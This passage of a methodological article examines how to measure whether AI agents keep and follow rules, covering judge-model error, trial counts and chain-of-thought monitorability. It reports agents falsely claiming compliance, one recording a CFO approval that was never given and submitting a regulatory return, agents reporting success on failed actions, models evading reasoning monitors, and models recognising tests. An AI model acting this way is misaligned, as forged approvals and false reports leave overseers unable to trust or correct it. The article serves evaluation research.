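Agents that nobody accuses often claim that they followed the rule. In the 178 violations from *Unfinished-Bench*, 60 of the final reports falsely stated that the agent had complied. One agent, running on Muse Glimmer 30B, needed the chief financial officer's signature on a regulatory return. It recorded an approval that the officer had never given, submitted the return, and presented the approval as fact in its report. An investigator who relied on such reports would miss these violations, and relying on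 admissions like the Replit agent's would tend to lead to classifying every violation as deliberate.

Replit may have been able to find out more. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the company's rollback feature covers the AI's conversation context as well as database changes. If it restores that context accurately, an investigator could run the same tests as for Yue's inbox by questioning a copy of the agent from just before the deletion and repeating its next step with and without a reminder of the directive in replit.md.

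## How far the measurements can be trusted

An investigator who reruns the Replit agent's decision still has to judge whether each run broke the rule, decide how many runs are enough, and work out what the agent recalled. The copied session may also differ from real work in ways that change the agent's behavior. The resulting errors are sometimes as large as the differences studies report.

### Code and judge models

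Code can reliably grade an action that leaves a definite trace, such as an email address in a tool call, but deciding whether a summary retained a rule usually requires a judge model. Any two of Chen's three judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of contexts.

The link between lost policies and violations holds up despite this disagreement. When Chen replaced the judge with a keyword search, agents broke the policy in 1% of the runs where the search found it and 43% of those where it didn't. The share of policies lost is less certain. It was 78% with the original judge and 63% with the keyword search, though the search also covered two more models. Both figures include runs in which Chen had added text to make the loss more likely.

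On the real coding sessions in SWE-chat, Salle and colleagues' two judges agreed on 239 of 269 instructions (88.8%). Because both rated most instructions as having survived, they would have agreed on about two-thirds by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. GPT-5.6 Sol was the stricter judge in 22 of the 30 disagreements, so its loss rate was 24.5%, compared with 19% for the other judge.

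A judge also needs a default for unclear cases. Under the ProgramBench prompt, the judge had to count a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it. Under the prompt for detecting cheating, the judge had to answer "no" unless there was concrete evidence. Either default can shift the result if many cases are unclear.

If the judge wrongly reports that a rule survived summarization, an agent that no longer had the rule can appear to have ignored it. Suppose summaries drop a rule in 40 of 100 sessions, and agents break it in 16 of those 40 but always follow it in the other 60. If the judge reports that the rule survived in 10 of the 40, any violations in those 10 sessions will be wrongly counted as agents ignoring the rule.

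| | True count | Count with the judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions without the rule | 40 | 30 |
| Violations in those sessions | 16 | 12 |
| Sessions with the rule | 60 | 70 |
| Violations in those sessions | 0 | 4 |

Suppose an overly lenient judge makes a quarter of the violations appear to come from agents that recalled the rule and ignored it. A developer might then retrain the model to fix a problem that exists only in the grading. An overly strict judge can cause the opposite mistake by classifying violations as failures to recall the rule when the agent did recall it.

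If people have labelled a sample of cases, the researcher can correct the share of absent rules:

**true share absent = (measured share − a) / (1 − a − b)**

Here a is the share of surfaced rules that the judge wrongly calls absent, and b is the share of absent rules that it wrongly calls surfaced. In the example, the judge calls the rule absent in 12 of 16 violations, or 75%. With a = 0 and b = 25%, the corrected share is 100%. The correction assumes that the judge makes errors equally often in sessions with and without violations.

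In SWE-chat, the summary had dropped the instruction in 7 of the 33 violations, or 21%. If the judges disagreed as often on these cases as on the rest, the second judge's verdicts would raise the share to about 26%. But with only 33 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the 21% runs from about 11% to 38%, so more data would improve this estimate more than a better judge would.

Judge models can also make an agent look better than it is. In Qin and Zhao's sales tests, Qwen3-8B initially seemed to end 21.4% of conversations safely. A simple text comparison then found an error that the rest of the scoring had missed. In every one of these conversations, the deciding message was an exact copy of something the customer had written earlier. When Qin and Zhao removed the copies that no tool record backed up, the rate fell to 3.0%.

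### How many runs without a failure are enough

A run of successes can come from luck. An agent that opens the right skill 95% of the time will do so in 10 consecutive trials about 60% of the time. To show at 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%, a tester needs enough trials that an agent at exactly 95% would pass them all less than 5% of the time. The number of trials n has to satisfy:

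**0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4**

The tester therefore needs 59 trials without a miss. Lee and colleagues use 60 in *Skill Roulette*. Higher rates require many more.

| Rate to establish at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |
| Above 99.9% | 2,995 |

High compliance rates matter because an agent may have to apply the same rule hundreds of times. If it follows the rule in 99% of decisions, and the decisions are independent, it has a 95% chance of breaking the rule at least once in 300 decisions.

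Zero violations in a small test can be misleading. GLM-5.1 broke no policy in the 27 runs of Chen's main compaction test, but it broke one in 15 runs of another test on the five company rules.

Repeating a test until it passes also weakens the result. An agent that opens the right skill exactly 95% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing the 60-trial check on a single attempt, but about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Lee and colleagues can revise a task or skill that fails, so they plan to report every attempt. They will also run 60 new trials for each kind of task after it passes, because the trials that qualified it would overstate the opening rate.

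### Many wordings of a few cases

Rewording a test case adds runs but little new information. Qin and Zhao's 912 confirmatory pairs consist of 48 wordings of each of 19 cases. If a model can't handle a customer who withdraws consent, it will probably fail most of the 48 wordings of that case. A researcher can learn little from those failures about the other 18 cases.

GPT-5 mini completed 7.5% of these 912 conversations safely. To estimate the uncertainty, Qin and Zhao drew 19 whole cases at random, with repeats allowed, and calculated the average. They did this 20,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages runs from 1.0% to 16.7%. If the conversations were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be narrower, from about 6% to 9%.

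A standard formula shows how much information the wordings add:

**effective number of runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of wordings per case, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a case. The effective number of independent runs falls from 912 when ρ is 0 to 19 when ρ is 1, because every wording of a case then has the same result. The wider interval for GPT-5 mini implies a ρ of roughly 0.4 and about 43 effective runs.

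Whether runs of the same case are treated as independent can decide whether a fix appears to work. One added prompt raised Qwen3-8B's safe completions from 3.0% to 8.6%. If the 912 runs were independent, that would be clear evidence of an improvement. After resampling whole cases, the interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 13.7 points, so the prompt may have had no effect. A developer with a fixed budget should usually write more cases before adding new wordings of existing ones. Repeated runs of the same wording still help measure how much an agent's behavior varies by chance, which Qin and Zhao couldn't estimate because they ran each item once.

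### What written reasoning shows about recall

A model can use a rule without writing it down, especially if it can solve hard problems without writing out the steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with considerable uncertainty because Astra solved nearly all the tasks.

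A person needs only seconds to recall "don't act until I tell you to" and connect it with a delete command. A model with these abilities could probably do the same without writing anything down, so the absence of a rule from its reasoning is very weak evidence that it failed to recall the rule. However, the math tests measure what a model can do without written reasoning, and they don't measure how often it leaves a rule out of its reasoning during ordinary work.

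The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than its authors expected. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over very long stretches of text. Forkast reports that when testers prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for its predecessor. The models in these tests were explicitly told to hide something, so the results don't show how often agents conceal a rule on their own.

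Models will probably become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of how OpenAI's training methods affect written reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase the model's control over what it writes. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

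Reasoning can also mention information that has no effect on the action. In *Experience Rot*, a study of outdated experience by Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), one agent noted that a tool's current definition no longer listed a field, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it before. A search of the agent's reasoning for the new definition would have found it.

Written reasoning is most useful when it states the rule specifically and the researcher also has a baseline from runs without the rule. If agents mention the rule in nearly every run but act almost exactly as they do without it, they recall the rule but it has little effect on their actions.

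### Signals inside the model

Attention weights and activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, can be measured without relying on what the model writes. Li, Liu and colleagues found that attention to a system prompt fell along with compliance, and Lin, Li and colleagues showed that disabling certain attention heads stopped a model from repeating a sentence. Neither study established whether a model had recalled a particular rule before a particular action.

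Attention to a rule doesn't show that the rule influenced the decision. Similarly, a classifier trained on activations to distinguish sessions with a rule from sessions without one may only learn to detect the rule's words in the context, which a text search can do with less computation.

An intervention would give better evidence. In a session where the agent has been waiting for approval, a researcher could disable the heads that attend most to the approval rule just before the next decision. If the agent then starts deleting, but doesn't when the researcher disables other heads, the rule was probably why it had been waiting. Outside researchers can do this only with models whose weights are available, such as gpt-oss-120b in the inbox experiment. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, they would need the developer's cooperation.

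### Whether the test rules resemble real ones

Researchers often insert a rule into an unrelated conversation history. The agent in that history never received the rule, so some of its replies may break it. For example, if a researcher adds "use metric units" to a conversation that already gives distances in miles, the model's input includes examples of the forbidden behavior. These examples may cause part of the low compliance in such tests.

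Rules taken from real sessions avoid this problem, but they aren't a complete sample either. Salle and colleagues used a model to extract instructions from SWE-chat and told it to include only explicit statements and to "favor precision over quantity". This left out rules that users only implied, which a summary is probably more likely to lose than explicit ones.

Tests often use formatting rules because code can check them, and these rules can be a fair substitute for arbitrary company policies. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of a rule to write emails only in English by 67 percentage points, and violations of a ban on emailing people outside the company by 62 points. Compaction affected general safety rules much less, so formatting rules are a poor substitute for those.

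A realistic test should also include cases where the action is allowed. All 19 of Qin and Zhao's confirmatory cases either prohibit the action the agent is pressured to take or attach a condition to it, so an agent could score well by refusing everything and handing each customer to a person. Their benchmark has six cases that permit the action, but the published results don't include them.

### Histories that the agent didn't produce

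A hand-written history can make an agent look more careful than it is. Xu and colleagues studied agents that had successfully used a calendar, task list or mail service before it changed without notice. In one task, an agent schedules an event and lists the participants under "attendees". The service then renames that field "guests", and the agent uses "attendees" again on the next task. The service accepts the request but stores the event without participants, and the agent reports success.

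The researchers compared three groups of agents on the same final tasks. One had no experience with the service, one had used the current version, and one had outdated experience from a different version. When the documentation didn't explain what certain values meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with current experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, and those with outdated experience in 26% to 49%. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, even though they could have found it with one search.

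Xu and colleagues measured how much lower an agent's success rate was with outdated experience than with valid experience. They did this both when the agent had done the earlier task itself and when it was given a record of that task that they had written.

| Source of the earlier task | Agents that checked the stored result | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 30% | 46% |
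| Written by the researchers, without a check | 17% | 58% |
| Written by the researchers, with a check | 84% | 88% |

The performance loss was 0.54 with the agents' own experience and 0.11 with the hand-written history that included a check. Agents copied the check along with the rest of the procedure. Copying the check doesn't explain the whole difference, because agents also did better with the hand-written history that had no check, even though they checked less often.

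The same thing could happen in a test of Yue's rule. If the researcher writes a history in which the agent asks for approval before every deletion, the agent may keep asking because it has examples to copy. The test would then be weak evidence of whether an agent would ask after spending two hours reading emails without needing approval.

The study also shows that the placement of an instruction can matter as much as its content. Telling agents to read the documentation raised success from 46% to 99% when the instruction was next to the final request. The same instruction lowered success to 29% when it was in the system prompt, because agents followed it in the earlier task but almost never in the final one. A researcher who tried only the system prompt could wrongly conclude that the instruction was useless.

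These results come from six models and small artificial services. Real changes to software may produce error messages, which would give an agent a reason to check.

### Models that recognize a test

An agent may follow a rule more carefully if it suspects it is being tested. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that this awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

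The possible error is large. If agents recognize 41.1% of test runs as tests and never break the rule in those, a measured violation rate of 10% means a rate of 17% in the other runs, and the 17% is the better guide to real use. This is an illustration, because recognizing a test doesn't always change what an agent does. The 41.1% figure may also be too low, since a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

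Comparing violations in runs with and without signs of recognition is a useful first check, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Continuing copies of real sessions is better, because they contain the ordinary clutter that artificial tasks lack. The tools in those copies must still be simulated so that the test can't, for example, delete someone's real mail.

### What to report

Two studies of rule-following are easier to compare if each one states:

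- the exact wording of the rule, who gave it, and where it first appeared
- whether someone checked the exact context at each decision, and how often the rule was in it
- compliance without the rule and with the rule restored, next to the main result
- what graded the actions and what graded the rule's survival, with each grader's errors in both directions on a sample that people labelled
- the number of separate cases, the runs per case, and a confidence interval that treats wordings of the same case as related
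- how often the agent took the same action when it was allowed
- whether the history came from the agent's own work
- the model, its reasoning effort and the harness, along with the model and prompt that wrote any summaries
- how many runs showed signs that the agent had recognized the test
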